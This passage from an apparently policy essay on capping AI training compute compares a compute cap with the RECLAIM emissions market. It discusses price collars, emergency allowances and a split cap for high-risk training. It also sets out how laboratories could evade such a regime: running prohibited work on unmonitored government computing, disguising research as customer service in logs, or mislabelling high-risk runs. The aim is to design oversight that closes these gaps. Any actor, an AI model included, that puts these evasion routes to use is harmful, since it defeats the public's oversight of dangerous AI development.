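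One response is to count government computing within the cap from the start. If the authority sets aside 100 of its 1,000 allowances for public use, firms have 900 left, but an emergency does not immediately raise the total. If it exempts the same computing instead, the real cap is 1,100. An exemption would also create places that auditors cannot enter. Lifland argues that the way to defeat almost any limit on AI development is to do the prohibited work on computing that nobody effectively monitors, and an exemption would give a company with a secret government contract a place to do it.

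Temporary relief from a cap is particularly dangerous when the cap covers training. RECLAIM's executive order was in force for three months before the board voted on permanent rules, and the regulator could still deduct the extra emissions from later allocations. Under a compute cap, three months may be enough for a laboratory to train a model that the cap was meant to prevent, and deducting allowances later would not undo the training. Any emergency power to issue extra allowances should therefore exclude high-risk training.

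### A hard limit on the most dangerous runs

An authority could split the cap in two. It would issue a fixed number of allowances for the most dangerous training, with no ceiling sales, outside credits or banking, and put all other computing under a price collar. It would still need a separate limit on each training run.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 allowances are for high-risk training and the other 800 are ordinary allowances for everything else, and firms in both parts respond to prices as in the worked example. If demand doubles, the authority sells 200 extra ordinary allowances at $2 million each. The number of high-risk allowances stays at 200, and their price rises to $4.25 million. Total computing rises to 1,200 allowances, a fifth above the cap, but none of the excess is in high-risk training, where it could do irreversible harm.

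The split also changes who wants the cap repealed. In RECLAIM, factories suffered from a shortage that power plants had caused, although the factories' own emissions were well below their initial allocations. A collar would give hospitals, universities and small software firms a known maximum price, so they would have less reason to join the leading laboratories in opposing the limit. (South Coast AQMD divided its market the other way round, with a fixed fee for the largest polluters and the cap for everyone else.)

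Critics can object that the hard limit would fall on the few firms best able to resist it, and they are right that such a limit, with a very high price, invites the kind of intervention seen in 2001. The authority could avoid a visible price by licensing each training run individually and banning trade in the licences. But officials would then decide which laboratory went first, and the laboratories that had to wait would lobby them directly.

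The boundary between the parts would be the main source of disputes. At normal demand both kinds of allowance cost about $1.1 million, so a laboratory gains little by mislabelling a run. When demand doubles, their prices differ by $2.25 million, and a laboratory saves $225 million by passing off a high-risk run that needs 100 allowances as ordinary work. If auditors detect half of such cases, the penalty has to exceed $450 million to deter mislabelling. A laboratory that could not buy enough high-risk allowances at any price would have an even stronger motive to mislabel.

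To police the boundary, auditors would have to check how laboratories use their computing. That could be difficult because, in Lifland's example, research would look like ordinary customer service in the logs. A company might do the research with a model it offers to customers and then bring the results back inside, or it might use a competitor's public model for the same purpose.

A limit on training runs could also restrict the wrong activity. Lifland would rather cap the computing that companies use for AI research and development. Delaying only the training runs would create the software overhang described earlier, and other developers could steal or copy the unused improvements. If the authority caps research computing, it should set a fixed amount, because a percentage would let the collar on ordinary computing loosen the hard limit. Under a 10% limit, for example, a company that goes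 from 200 to 250 allowances by buying at the price ceiling could increase its research computing from 20 to 25.

Fixed definitions would soon be out of date as algorithms improve, so officials would have to move the boundary, and each move would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to someone. The authority could reduce the gain from relabelling by treating every large run as high-risk until an auditor clears it. Developers of harmless large models, such as weather models, would then have to wait for clearance or pay the higher price, so they too would have a reason to lobby for a looser limit.
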